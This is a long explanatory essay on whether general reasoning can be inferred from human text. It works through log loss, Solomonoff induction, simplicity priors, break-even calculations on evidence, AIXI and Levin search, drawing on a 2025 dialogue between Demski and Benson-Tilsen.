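# Can general intelligence be inferred from human text? The arguments from simplicity priors, evidence and imitation

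## What exactly is being asked?

Language models are computer programs that give a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Companies train the best-known ones, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on very large collections of human writing. The people who wrote these texts were reasoning as they proved theorems, argued, fixed code and changed their minds. Does a program that fits their writing closely enough also learn to reason? Researchers disagree. Some think general reasoning is the simplest thing that could account for so much varied text, so a learner that prefers simple explanations should arrive at it. Others think text records the results of thinking but too little of the thinking itself, so a learner that fits it acquires a huge number of those results without the ability to reason.

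In this dispute, general reasoning, or general intelligence, roughly means the ability to form new concepts and procedures and use them on problems unlike any the reasoner has met. People disagree somewhat about the exact meaning, but this definition is enough to begin with.

### Learning to predict text

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After "The capital of France is", a good model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 over thousands of other tokens. Its log loss, measured in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next, so the loss is higher when that probability is lower. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, 1/8 gives three bits, and the 0.9 on "Paris" gives about 0.15 bits. Training adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to reduce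 the average loss over the corpus, the body of text it learns from.

Developers call this stage pretraining and its result a base model. Pretraining is imitation in a strict sense, because the only measure of success is how well the model's probabilities match what people wrote. If most people who wrote down a certain sum got it wrong, the model lowers its loss by predicting the wrong answer.

Reinforcement learning uses scores to adjust a model's parameters. For example, a model might write a hundred chains of thought (the intermediate steps before an answer) for an arithmetic problem. A calculator checks each answer, and training adjusts the parameters to make the correct attempts more likely. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, compared pretraining with reinforcement learning in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written dialogue with fellow researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.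 He argued that pretraining alone can at best reach whatever humans can produce a lot of data for. Training on human ratings raises that limit to what humans can recognise as better or worse, and training on problems with checkable answers raises it again, to whatever a test can measure.

So a score gives the model evidence that was not in the corpus. When a model reasons well after reinforcement learning, it may have learned to do so from the text or from the scores. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the human world champion at Go in 2016, is an early example of this ambiguity. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page in the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites AlphaGo as a sign that a system can learn general strategies from its training and perhaps find patterns that people had missed. But AlphaGo learned both from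 human games and from games against itself, so its victory doesn't show how well it would have played after learning from the human games alone.

Theorists often describe learning in Bayesian terms. A prior is the weight a learner gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. Bayesian updating multiplies that weight by the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and the learner starts out thinking the fair coin 1,024 times likelier. Each head doubles the odds that the coin is two-headed, because the probability of heads is 1 for a two-headed coin and 1/2 for a fair one. After ten heads in a row, the two hypotheses are equally likely. After another ten, the two-headed coin is 1,024 times likelier.

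Evidence that doubles the odds of one hypothesis over another amounts to one bit, the same unit used for log loss. Each time the coin lands heads, the fair-coin hypothesis incurs one bit of loss and its rival incurs none. In general, the difference in total log loss between two hypotheses equals the evidence for the one with the lower loss. Lowering a model's loss therefore means moving towards hypotheses that the text supports. However, a neural network doesn't keep a list of weighted hypotheses, and people disagree about how closely its training resembles Bayesian updating.

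A simplicity prior gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. In a common form, each extra bit of description halves the weight. Suppose the first thousand digits of a sequence alternate between 0 and 1. The rules "keep alternating" and "alternate for a thousand digits, then print sevens" fit these digits equally well, but the prior favours the first because its description is shorter.

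### Inferential distance, in bits and in steps

The phrase "inferential distance" comes from *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's (2007) discussion of why explanations fail. It refers to the steps between what an audience already accepts and the claim a speaker wants to make. In his example, a biologist defends evolution as the simplest explanation. A physicist needs little more persuading, having learned from the history of science that simple theories repeatedly succeeded. Someone without that background finds the idea interesting but not decisive, because the biologist hasn't explained why simplicity should count for so much. Yudkowsky suggested that people underestimate such gaps because their ancestors lived in bands of at most 200 people, where everyone had the same background knowledge and nobody had to explain more than one new concept. *Inferential Distance*,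 a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, defines the distance between two people as the number of steps or concepts one must share before the other understands the point.

A language model in pretraining has no speaker who returns to an earlier step when it fails to follow. For such a learner, the relevant distance is from its prior to a hypothesis. How much has to happen before a learner that starts with little more than a bias toward short descriptions assigns most of its probability to "general reasoners wrote this, and they work as follows"? That question involves two quantities, and arguments about it go wrong when they substitute one for the other.

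One quantity is evidence. The two-headed coin lay ten bits away from the learner in the example, and ten heads covered the distance. Under a simplicity prior, a hypothesis that takes a million bits to describe starts roughly a million bits behind a very short rival, and the data must favour it by that much before it draws level. (The length of the shortest program that produces a given object is its Kolmogorov complexity.)

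The other quantity is search, the number of computational steps a learner needs to find the hypothesis. A problem can require a lot of one quantity and very little of the other. Estimating a coin's bias to six decimal places takes about a trillion tosses but almost no computation beyond counting heads. In contrast, the product of two very large prime numbers determines its factors exactly, so no further evidence could help, but an ordinary computer may take longer to find them than anyone can wait.

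A reader of the 2025 dialogue pointed out that Demski had mixed up the two. Demski had taken up another person's suggestion that language models might reach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning every conclusion that follows from some combination of what people already know. The reader replied that the deductive closure of the axioms of set theory alone contains every theorem provable from them, and that even a program that tries all possible proofs in turn would find them given unlimited time. Demski agreed that he should have put computational bounds on the idea. Deriving any of those theorems from the axioms requires zero additional bits of information, but most would take too much computation to find in practice.

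*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* extends the point by arguing that there are probably mathematical limits on how fast anything can learn, because a learner has to build its inferences one after another. If so, a learner could run out of time before reaching a hypothesis, even if the corpus held ample evidence for it.

### What would count as general intelligence?

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter in 2007 treated intelligence as success at achieving goals across a wide range of environments. François Chollet proposed in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much practice it had. Benson-Tilsen asks whether a mind forms its concepts for itself or copies them. A system trained on ten million worked algebra problems might do as well on new ones as a student who practised on fifty. The two would be equal in algebra by Legg and Hutter's standard,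 but the student would be far ahead by Chollet's, unless the student started with much more. Their results would do very little to answer Benson-Tilsen's question, since either of them might have copied the idea of an unknown quantity from a textbook.

The case for text is easiest to make on the success account, which ignores how a system acquired its skills, because a large enough stock of copied procedures may cover a great many environments. The case is harder to make if the system must succeed consistently. *Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, ties intelligence to the complexity of a domain and to how uniformly a system succeeds within it. A system that excels at well-documented problems but does badly on closely related ones would presumably score poorly.

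On the efficiency account, if a model needs far more text than any person will ever read, that counts against its being generally intelligent, whatever it can do after training. The intuition, according to *AI Learning Efficiency*, is that a system that is bad at learning probably lacks anything we would want to call general intelligence, even if it came with many abilities.

Benson-Tilsen sets the most demanding standard. In the dialogue, he distinguishes between having an idea "originarily", by originating it in one's own mind, and having it by copying. He says children mostly work out the concept of a chair on their own and then attach the word to it. An idea can be originary even if other people already know it. In an earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he held that a language model's concepts are mostly "in the data". In his view, the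 model can combine these concepts and draw new deductions from them within some range, but the concepts do not grow, and the model does not rework them to fit a new context.

It is hard to say what evidence would meet this standard, as the dialogue shows. Demski cited an experiment in which Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained models only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and found that the models could sometimes write out the function's code. Demski took this as a small amount of concept learning by induction. Benson-Tilsen replied that the models had only connected elements they already had to a new label, which he thought was not the important part. In the comments, a reader offered AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to programs and an automatic test keeps the good ones. It had found a way to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications.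 Benson-Tilsen expected such gains wherever there is laborious algebra to do, and said that producing mathematical concepts originarily would be a fairly strong sign of general intelligence. Someone later asked whether AI solutions to open mathematical problems had changed his mind, and he answered "very little", adding that the matter was hard to evaluate. He would be surprised if mathematicians began taking concepts directly from the models' reasoning and building theory on them, but he allowed that even those concepts might turn out to be available without much general intelligence.

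Demski worried that "creativity" would keep shrinking to cover only what machines cannot yet do, and the last concession gives some support to that worry. Benson-Tilsen acknowledged that his descriptions were speculative hints at something neither of them had yet grasped. A vague criterion can still point at something real, but it cannot settle a dispute until somebody says in advance what would satisfy it.

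General intelligence may also not be a single thing. Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that it is the ability to use information to reach a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, and that this ability comes in degrees along many dimensions. They doubt that seeing the shapes of objects in a cluttered room and solving a verbal puzzle belong to one capacity, though both take intelligence. There is no neutral way to weight all the goals and environments, so a system that scores 3.56 on one formula will get a quite different score on another that is about as plausible.

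The Astral Codex Ten post *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* offers a counterpoint by comparing intelligence to physical strength. Arm strength and leg strength are different, but they correlate because health, age, hormones and exercise affect all the muscles at once, so it makes sense to call one person stronger than another. The comparison is fair for people, but it applies to language models only if something similar links their abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a reason to doubt this. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but nobody concludes that they match people overall, because an IQ score's predictions about a person apply within one species.

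If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, text might teach some components of intelligence and not others. That would not settle the dispute, which is only about the ability to form new concepts and use them on unfamiliar problems. A learner could have that ability without human eyesight or a human grip.

### Three claims that look like one

"Text can yield general reasoning" may mean any of the following.

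- *Information:* the corpus contains enough evidence to single out general reasoning, for a learner with unlimited computing time.
- *Extraction:* a learner that people could actually build and run would find it there.
- *Achievement:* existing models have found it there.

Achievement implies extraction, and extraction implies information if the prior stays the same. The prior matters because a learner with most of general reasoning built in would need very little from the text. The reverse implications don't hold. The product of two primes contains full information about its factors, but extraction can still fail. Similarly, a language model's failure on a novel problem is evidence against achievement, but not against the information claim.

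The achievement claim is also harder to establish than it looks, because it requires showing both that the reasoning exists and that it came from text. A capable model that has been through reinforcement learning has learned from more than text. Capable output is also weaker evidence in a machine than in a person. If somebody talks fluently about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, listeners rightly infer that the speaker could recognise the same structures in a new setting or alter a definition and see what follows. In an earlier essay, Benson-Tilsen argues that this inference is broken when the speaker is a language model, since training optimises the model for short, scorable tasks with plenty of examples. He says that people who raised their estimate of the models on seeing such behaviour should also have lowered their estimate of how much general intelligence the behaviour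 requires, and he calls this the "missing update". Demski agreed with something like this.

Some disputes about whether AI has achieved general intelligence have nothing to do with text. Part of the argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, published by Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, is over whether general intelligence needs a body. We could settle that question either way without learning anything new about what a corpus contains.

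### Where Benson-Tilsen and Demski part

The stated topic of the 2025 dialogue between Demski and Benson-Tilsen was when AI far beyond human ability would arrive. Demski's probability that it would arrive by about 2030 ranged from 60 to 30 per cent and was lowest at the end of the dialogue. Benson-Tilsen's was about 0.5 to 1 per cent. Their underlying disagreement was about what current training could possibly find.

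Benson-Tilsen anticipated two replies to his doubts. The first is that a big enough neural network contains, somewhere among its possible settings, a circuit that reasons. He thought this was irrelevant, because training does not search through every circuit of a given size, and only the ones it can reach matter. The second is that the training data captures the core algorithms of intelligence well enough. He granted that this "would be a crux", meaning that his wider view would depend on it, but he saw no reason to believe it, given how seldom people write down their false starts and discarded ideas.

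Demski accepted that his position requires both that the algorithms be available for selection and that the data select them. He called this pair a "double crux", meaning a claim that would change either party's position if they changed their minds about it, and later called it only a probable one. Benson-Tilsen had described only the claim about data that way.

Demski also observed that the two conditions trade off: the easier a hypothesis is to represent, the less evidence the data has to provide. As in the coin example, a shorter distance requires fewer bits of evidence. But the trade-off does not address the other part of the complaint, because "accessible" refers to search. Training might never find a hypothesis, even one with a short description and strong support in the corpus.

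Benson-Tilsen was convinced that something large and difficult was missing, and he said this conviction was fundamentally a matter of priors. He compared the problem to building a bridge, which does not assemble itself from a pile of scrap steel, and he saw no strong evidence that anyone has most of the ideas a mind requires. Demski disagreed, but his view was also an expectation. AI had kept advancing through scale and small improvements, and he thought "more of the same" could supply the rest. Neither man had an estimate of how long a description of general reasoning would be, or of how much evidence for it a page of text provides.

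## How much evidence picks out one explanation?

Demski's trade-off, in which a hypothesis that is easier to represent needs less evidence, has an exact mathematical form in the general theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. He described a learner that starts with no knowledge of any subject, only a preference for short descriptions. In 1978 he proved a limit on the total expected error that this lack of knowledge could cause in its predictions.

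### Weighing hypotheses by their length

Solomonoff's theory measures descriptions by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the data on some fixed general-purpose computer. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, since a program that produces them is very unlikely to be much shorter than the list of results. The idea is named after Andrey Kolmogorov, but Solomonoff had already introduced it as an auxiliary step in his own theory, according to the memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*.

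A hypothesis about text also has a complexity, K. Here, a hypothesis is a program that gives a probability to each possible next token, and K is the length of the shortest program that gives the same probabilities. Solomonoff's prior gives the hypothesis a weight of about $2^{-K}$, so every hypothesis that a computer can run gets a weight above zero.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) shows that the same preference for short programs appears if the learner starts by treating all programs alike. If every string of 100 bits is a possible program, a program that needs only 20 bits can be followed by any 80 bits of padding, so it begins $2^{80}$ of the strings. A 30-bit program begins $2^{70}$ of them, which is 1,024 times fewer. Choosing the 100 bits by coin toss would therefore produce the shorter program 1,024 times as often.

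### A limit on the total loss

Solomonoff's learner predicts by averaging. It takes the probability that each hypothesis gives to a text, multiplies it by that hypothesis's weight, and adds up the results. Call the total M(x), where x is the whole text so far, and let μ be any one of the hypotheses. Since μ contributes its own share to the sum and no other share is negative,

$$M(x) \geq 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x).$$

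Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides turns these probabilities into log loss:

$$-\log_2 M(x) \leq -\log_2 \mu(x) + K(\mu).$$

The learner's total log loss exceeds μ's by at most K bits, however long the text is. If μ is the true source of the text, no predictor has a lower expected loss than μ, so not knowing the source in advance adds at most K bits to the learner's expected loss. For a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the average excess loss over a million tokens is at most a thousandth of a bit per token.

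Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the squared gaps between the learner's probabilities and the true ones have an expected total of at most about 0.69 times K, plus a constant. Later work also covered log loss, and Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extended the theory from sequences of 0s and 1s to any finite alphabet, such as a vocabulary of tokens.

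The bound therefore means that picking out a hypothesis takes as many bits of evidence as there are bits in its description. Data compression gives another way to see this. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) explains that a model's log loss on a token is also the number of bits a good code needs to store that token using the model. Someone who wants to send a text in as few bits as possible can send a program that predicts it well, followed by the corrections needed to recover the exact text. A longer program is worth sending only if it shortens the corrections by more than its extra length.

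The bound limits the total loss but not when the learner incurs it. A source might print zeros for a billion digits and then switch to something complicated, and the learner would lose most of its K bits after the switch. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, proved a bound on future errors that depends on the complexity of the source given the data so far, so what the learner has already read can lower the bound. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate this with a sequence that repeats one image whose shortest description is about a million bits. At first the bound allows about a million errors. After the learner has seen the image once, a very short program can describe the rest by copying it.

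The bound also guarantees good prediction, which isn't quite the same as finding one explanation. If two hypotheses assign the same probabilities to everything in the corpus, the corpus contains zero bits of evidence for one over the other, and their relative odds are the same as they were under the prior.

### A break-even calculation

Two hypotheses might explain a corpus of ten trillion ($10^{13}$) tokens. The first is shallow and consists of facts, phrases and statistical patterns. The second also includes a general reasoning procedure, which adds a billion ($10^9$) bits to its description. Both numbers are illustrative, and the real length of a description of general reasoning is a separate question.

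The reasoning hypothesis starts a billion bits behind the shallow one. To catch up, its total log loss over the corpus has to be a billion bits lower, or 0.0001 bits per token on average. Most tokens probably don't depend on reasoning. If one in 1,000 does, the whole difference has to come from ten billion tokens, at an average of 0.1 bits each. Lowering the loss on a token by 0.1 bits means giving that token about 7 per cent more probability, for instance 0.54 where the shallow hypothesis gave 0.50.

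Near the break-even point, a small difference in bits per reasoning token changes which hypothesis is more likely. At 0.11 bits, the reasoning hypothesis is 100 million bits ahead, which makes it $2^{100{,}000{,}000}$ times as likely as its rival, while at 0.09 bits it is 100 million bits behind.

The calculation seems to favor the case for text strongly, but the result depends heavily on how often reasoning matters. If only one token in a million depends on reasoning, the reasoning hypothesis must save 100 bits on each of ten million tokens, or a billion bits in total. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a shallow hypothesis can give every token the same probability and encode each one in about 17 bits. The reasoning hypothesis could therefore save at most about 170 million bits, which is too few for it to be favored.

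Repetition also reduces how much evidence a given amount of text provides. If a proof appears on a hundred websites, a learner that has read it once can predict the other 99 copies from memory, so they add very little support for the reasoning hypothesis.

Shallow hypotheses can also improve. Suppose one adds a million bits of stored answers to common problems, and these save 0.05 bits per token on a fifth of the reasoning tokens. The hypothesis is then a million bits longer but saves 100 million bits on the text. To match it, the reasoning hypothesis must now save about 0.11 bits per reasoning token instead of 0.1. It has to beat the best collection of shortcuts in length and fit combined, and it gains most from problems too varied for any such collection to cover.

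### The falling apple

Yudkowsky made a much stronger claim about evidence in *That Alien Message* (2008). In this story, people on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 see stars brighten and dim in a pattern that delivers one bit per second. The first 4,194,304 bits encode a grid. After years of analysis, many of them conclude that it shows objects from a five-dimensional space. A second grid arrives ten years after the first and fits small motions in that space.

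Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claimed that a superintelligent Bayesian reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still find Newton's theory more probable. He accepted only the limits set by how much information the data contains. A learner cannot expect one more bit of data to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and it learns no more from a redundant message than from a compressed version.

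The arithmetic partly supports him. One uncompressed frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, contains over seven million bits. If all of them were informative, they could in principle single out a hypothesis with an initial weight of $2^{-7{,}000{,}000}$.

But a learner with an untainted simplicity prior has to rule out many other possible worlds before it settles on ours. It has never seen an object, a camera or a planet. Some of those worlds have short laws that look nothing like ours, and some contain only a program that draws apples. The learner would need much of the evidence in the frames just to work out that they are flat pictures of a solid scene. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a computational physicist takes the claim to mean that the reasoner has only the three frames, and argues that the claim is wrong or at least misleading.

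The frames also contain almost no evidence for choosing between Newton's and Einstein's theories, whose predictions about an apple falling near the Earth's surface differ far too little for a webcam to register. Newton's law takes fewer symbols to write down, so under a simplicity prior it would start out more probable than relativity and remain so. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's claim, which was only that relativity would be under consideration. But a learner that weighs every computable hypothesis is considering relativity before it sees any frames. The claim is interesting only if the frames make relativity much more probable than the countless alternatives, and the story doesn't show that they would.

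Another attempt to support the claim used a Cornell University program that had derived equations of motion from measurements of a mechanical device. In the discussion of *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, critics pointed out that the researchers had set the program to look for conserved quantities and had chosen a device where that would help. The program needed so little data because people had supplied most of the prior. A commenter who was apparently Yudkowsky called the result "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo" and agreed that it did not support what he had said.

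A corpus is far larger than three frames, so the case for inferring general intelligence from text doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's claim. The apple example is still a useful warning that data can contain millions of bits, almost none of which help distinguish between two theories.

### Short in which language?

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Rathmanner and Hutter note that, for any string, somebody could design a general-purpose computer on which the string's shortest program is a single bit. The designer would build the string into the machine. Defenders of the shallow hypothesis and of general reasoning could therefore each choose a machine that makes their own explanation short.

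Solomonoff's reply was the invariance theorem. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by first running an interpreter, a program that translates the other machine's instructions. So an object's complexity on one machine differs from its complexity on another by at most the length of the longer of the two interpreters, whatever the object. If neither interpreter is longer than a million bits, changing machines alters the billion-bit gap in the example by at most two million bits, or 0.2 per cent.

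That works well for machines that are about equally plain. It fails for a machine with a general reasoner built in, because the interpreter then contains the reasoner whose length is in dispute, and the gap can disappear. Rathmanner and Hutter would exclude such machines by requiring a "natural" one, which has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. They admit that nobody has agreed on a reference machine, and that choosing the most natural one would be circular. They also reply that enough data, including everything the learner already knows, eventually outweighs the choice of machine.

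The objection matters less to the dispute about text than it first appears, because nobody on either side proposes to measure simplicity on a machine designed to contain a mind. But anyone who claims that general reasoning is close to a general prior still has to specify which prior they mean, and choosing one that implicitly includes human concepts assumes part of the conclusion.

### Why favour simplicity at all?

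In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". Something is grue if people examine it before a certain date and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. Every emerald examined before that date has been both green and grue. Why should we expect the next one, examined after the date, to be green rather than blue?

Whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the language used to define them. In English, green is simpler, because the definition of grue mentions a date. But Goodman imagined speakers who grow up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the colours. To them, green is the complicated word, since a green thing is grue before the date and bleen after it. The simplicity prior doesn't determine which language to start from, and observing more emeralds before the date won't settle the question, because both hypotheses predict the same colour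 until then.

The invariance theorem is a partial answer. Translating between the two languages takes a short program, so a learner that starts from "grue" loses only a small, fixed number of bits when the date comes, and then predicts correctly. This is reassuring about total loss over a long future, but much less so about the first case after the change.

General reasoning has to work in such first cases. The hypotheses "people reason in this way" and "people reason in this way on the kinds of problem found in the corpus, and otherwise guess" make the same predictions throughout the corpus, so only the prior can favor one over the other. In any ordinary programming language the restricted version is longer, since it needs the reasoning procedure plus a test for when to stop using it. But it could be the shorter one if it can replace the general procedure with a shorter set of shortcuts.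 Whether it can depends on facts about reasoning and text that Goodman's puzzle doesn't settle.

David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorems of 1997 provide another argument against relying on simplicity. They imply that every learning algorithm does equally well when averaged over all possible data sets. If all sequences of 100 binary digits are equally likely, for example, then the last digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first 99 are, so every method of guessing it is right half the time.

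Rathmanner and Hutter reply that nobody has reason to treat all data sets as equally likely, because the world is full of structure. David Hume's objection applies, since people know about this structure only from past experience and need induction to extend it to the future. For text, however, the reply can be defended without justifying induction in general. If all strings were equally likely, a program could compress human writing substantially only through extraordinary luck, yet many programs do so. The theorems' assumption is therefore false for the corpus. It could still be true for problems beyond the corpus, but then human reasoning would fail on them too.

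Any learner must also favour some short programs. It can't give equal weight to infinitely many hypotheses, because the weights have to add up to one, so most long programs must get tiny weights whatever the prior. This doesn't show that the true hypothesis is likely to be short. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff's theory cannot justify a preference for simplicity. In his view, the theory really assumes effectiveness, roughly that a computer could generate the patterns. That assumption is fairly mild for human text, unless human thought does something that no computer could imitate.

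### When no hypothesis is true

The bound compares the learner with the true source, which for human writing includes the writers' lives and the world they wrote about. An exact description of that source might well be longer than the corpus, in which case the bound allows the learner to be wrong throughout the corpus.

The bound does not depend on μ being true, however. It holds for any text and for any hypothesis with a weight in the prior, so the learner also comes within K bits of every imperfect predictor that a computer can run. Rathmanner and Hutter give a version that holds even for sources no computer could generate, such as a coin whose exact bias is a number that no program can calculate. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) derives a similar guarantee without assuming that the data came from any probability distribution. The billion-bit reasoning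 procedure therefore only has to predict people's writing better than the shallow alternatives do, even if it is a rough model of how people think.

This reply works for Solomonoff's learner because its prior contains every computable hypothesis. A learner that people could build may consider far fewer. Suppose a learner can only store tables of answers. To add any two whole numbers below a million, it would need a trillion entries. More examples would fill in more of the table, but the learner could never replace it with the rule for carrying digits. When the range of hypotheses is restricted, Bayesian updating moves towards the available hypothesis with the lowest loss, which may not resemble how people arrived at their answers. Whether neural networks have a wide enough range of hypotheses, and suitable preferences among them, is a question about real training.

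### What the ideal leaves out

Nobody can build Solomonoff's learner. To calculate its predictions exactly, a computer would have to find out which programs print the text so far, but some programs run forever and no general test identifies all of them.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no computable substitute can have equally general guarantees. For any predictor that a computer can run on sequences of 0s and 1s, we can construct a sequence by writing down, at each step, the digit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor then loses at least one bit on every digit. Yet the sequence has a short description, consisting of the predictor's program and an instruction to choose the less likely digit each time. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg uses a generalisation of this argument to conclude that Solomonoff's attempt to satisfy two plausible demands about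 computability fails. He also doubts that the theory is a good ideal for machine learning.

Defenders answer that an ideal can guide practice even if nobody can reach it. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect chess, which would require searching through more games than there are atoms in the universe. Programs that searched only a small part of those games still beat the world champion. Solomonoff wrote in the abstract of a 2009 paper, listed in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, that the incomputability of his method "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". Putnam's sequence is also unlikely to come up in practice, since it is built only to defeat one predictor, and human text isn't written to do that.

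How good does an approximation have to be, though? Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied learners whose expected total log loss is within η bits of the ideal learner's. They found that the extra squared error, averaged over sources according to the prior, is at most about 0.69η. For a single source of complexity K it can be as large as η times $2^K$, give or take a constant factor. (AI tools drafted the proofs of this recent preprint, and Li and Teng say that they checked and revised them.)

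An example shows how the two results are compatible. A learner could copy the ideal one everywhere except after an opening that has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring. It would then give 0 and 1 equal probability for each of the next billion digits. Because the learner expects this opening so rarely, the flaw adds at most one bit to its expected total loss. But in a world where the opening does occur, it guesses blindly at a billion digits that the ideal learner might have predicted almost perfectly.

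So a low average loss on a corpus is weak evidence about rare problems, and unfamiliar problems are rare by definition. Li and Teng's results also suggest adding tasks from important but rare families to the training data. The guarantee for each family then depends on its share of the data rather than on how rare its tasks were originally, but someone has to know in advance which tasks to add.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* also notes that an ideal learner can commit to a universal prior at the start, whereas a learner with limited resources has to build up its preferences among explanations as it learns. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that good prediction is compatible with Solomonoff induction but can't establish it, so a learner's predictive success doesn't show whether its preferences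 resemble Solomonoff's.

The mathematics shows that a corpus could contain enough information to favour general reasoning, provided that general reasoning has a short enough description and improves enough predictions. It shows almost nothing about how to find that hypothesis. Each extra bit of description requires one more bit of evidence but doubles the number of possible programs. For a description of a billion bits, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ candidates, a number with about 300 million digits. Ten trillion tokens might supply enough evidence to choose among them, but no computer could try them one by one.

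## Is general reasoning simple enough to be inferred?

The break-even calculation used a figure of a billion bits for the description of a general reasoning procedure, but nobody knows the real figure. A shallow hypothesis never has to lose more than about 17 bits on a token. If one token in 1,000 depends on reasoning, a corpus of ten trillion tokens can therefore justify a description of at most about 170 billion bits. Can general reasoning be described in well under that many bits?

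### Intelligence in one line

Some descriptions of general intelligence are short enough to print here. The best known is AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced as AIξ in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2000) and discussed under its present name in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). It combines Solomonoff's prior with a rule for choosing actions. In each round the agent acts (a) and then receives an observation (o) and a reward (r). In round k of m, it takes the action

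$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The last sum covers every program q that would respond to the agent's actions with a given series of observations and rewards, where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. These programs are the agent's hypotheses about its surroundings, and it drops each one when experience contradicts it. In the rest of the formula, the agent plans ahead by averaging over the ways the world might respond, assuming that it will choose the best action at each future step.

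In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter argued that AIXI could learn any learnable task, probably better than any other unbiased agent. He also described it as a formal definition rather than an algorithm, since no computer can calculate its choices exactly. A definition can be short and exact without helping anyone find the thing it defines, as with "the shortest route through these thousand towns".

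Hutter's 2000 paper also described a version that a computer could run in principle. It does better than any agent that is at most l bits long and takes at most t steps per decision, but it needs about $t \times 2^l$ steps per decision itself.

### Trying every program

The same exponential growth in computing time appears in universal search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973. His method solves any problem whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) gives the whole procedure in a few lines. The search starts with a budget of two steps. It gives each program of l bits a share of $2^{-l}$ of the budget, so each extra bit halves the time a program gets to run. If no output passes the check, the search doubles the budget and starts again.

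If the best program has l bits and needs t steps, including the check, the search finishes within about $2^{l+1} \times t$ steps. The factor $2^{l+1}$ is the same for a ten-digit number as for one with ten million digits, which is why theorists call the method optimal. But the factor is enormous even for tiny programs. A 100-bit program is about as long as a dozen typed letters. If it needed a million steps, a computer that performed $10^{18}$ steps per second might have to search for about 80 billion years.

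*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes an algorithm that avoids this factor by searching through proofs. The algorithm spends a tenth of its time listing proofs that some program solves the problem within a stated time, another tenth calculating those time limits, and the rest running whichever program has the best limit so far. On large problems, it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program with a provable time limit, if that limit is quick to calculate.

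However, the algorithm has a fixed start-up time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, Hutter's bound on this time exceeds $2^{1000}$ steps, a number with 302 digits. He acknowledged that such constants are "tremendous" and that the result doesn't help with poorly specified problems, which presumably include most of what people reason about in writing.

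### Charging for time

AIXI and universal search show that a general method can have a short description if we ignore how long it takes to run. Levin proposed a measure of complexity that counts both. For an object x, it is

$$Kt(x) = \min_p\,\{\ell(p) + \log_2 t\},$$

where p can be any program that produces x within t steps. Doubling the running time therefore adds as much as one extra bit of length.

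A 400-bit program can solve a puzzle with 200 yes-or-no choices by trying every combination. This takes up to about $2^{200}$ steps, so its score under Levin's measure is 400 + 200 = 600. A second program has 500 bits because it includes a method for ruling out bad combinations early. It takes about a billion steps, or $2^{30}$, so its score is 500 + 30 = 530. A prior based on length alone would make the first program $2^{100}$ times as likely as the second, but under Levin's measure the second ranks higher because its score is 70 bits lower.

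The measure also removes most of the apparent simplicity of universal search. Suppose an efficient reasoner is l bits long and solves a problem in t steps, so the score for its answer is $l + \log_2 t$. A universal search might need only 1,000 bits of code, but it would take up to $2^{l+1} \times t$ steps to find the reasoner and its answer. The logarithm of that time is $l + 1 + \log_2 t$, so adding the search's own code makes its score about 1,000 bits worse than the reasoner's. The search's code is shorter only because it has to find the reasoner at run time, and each additional bit in the reasoner doubles the maximum search time.

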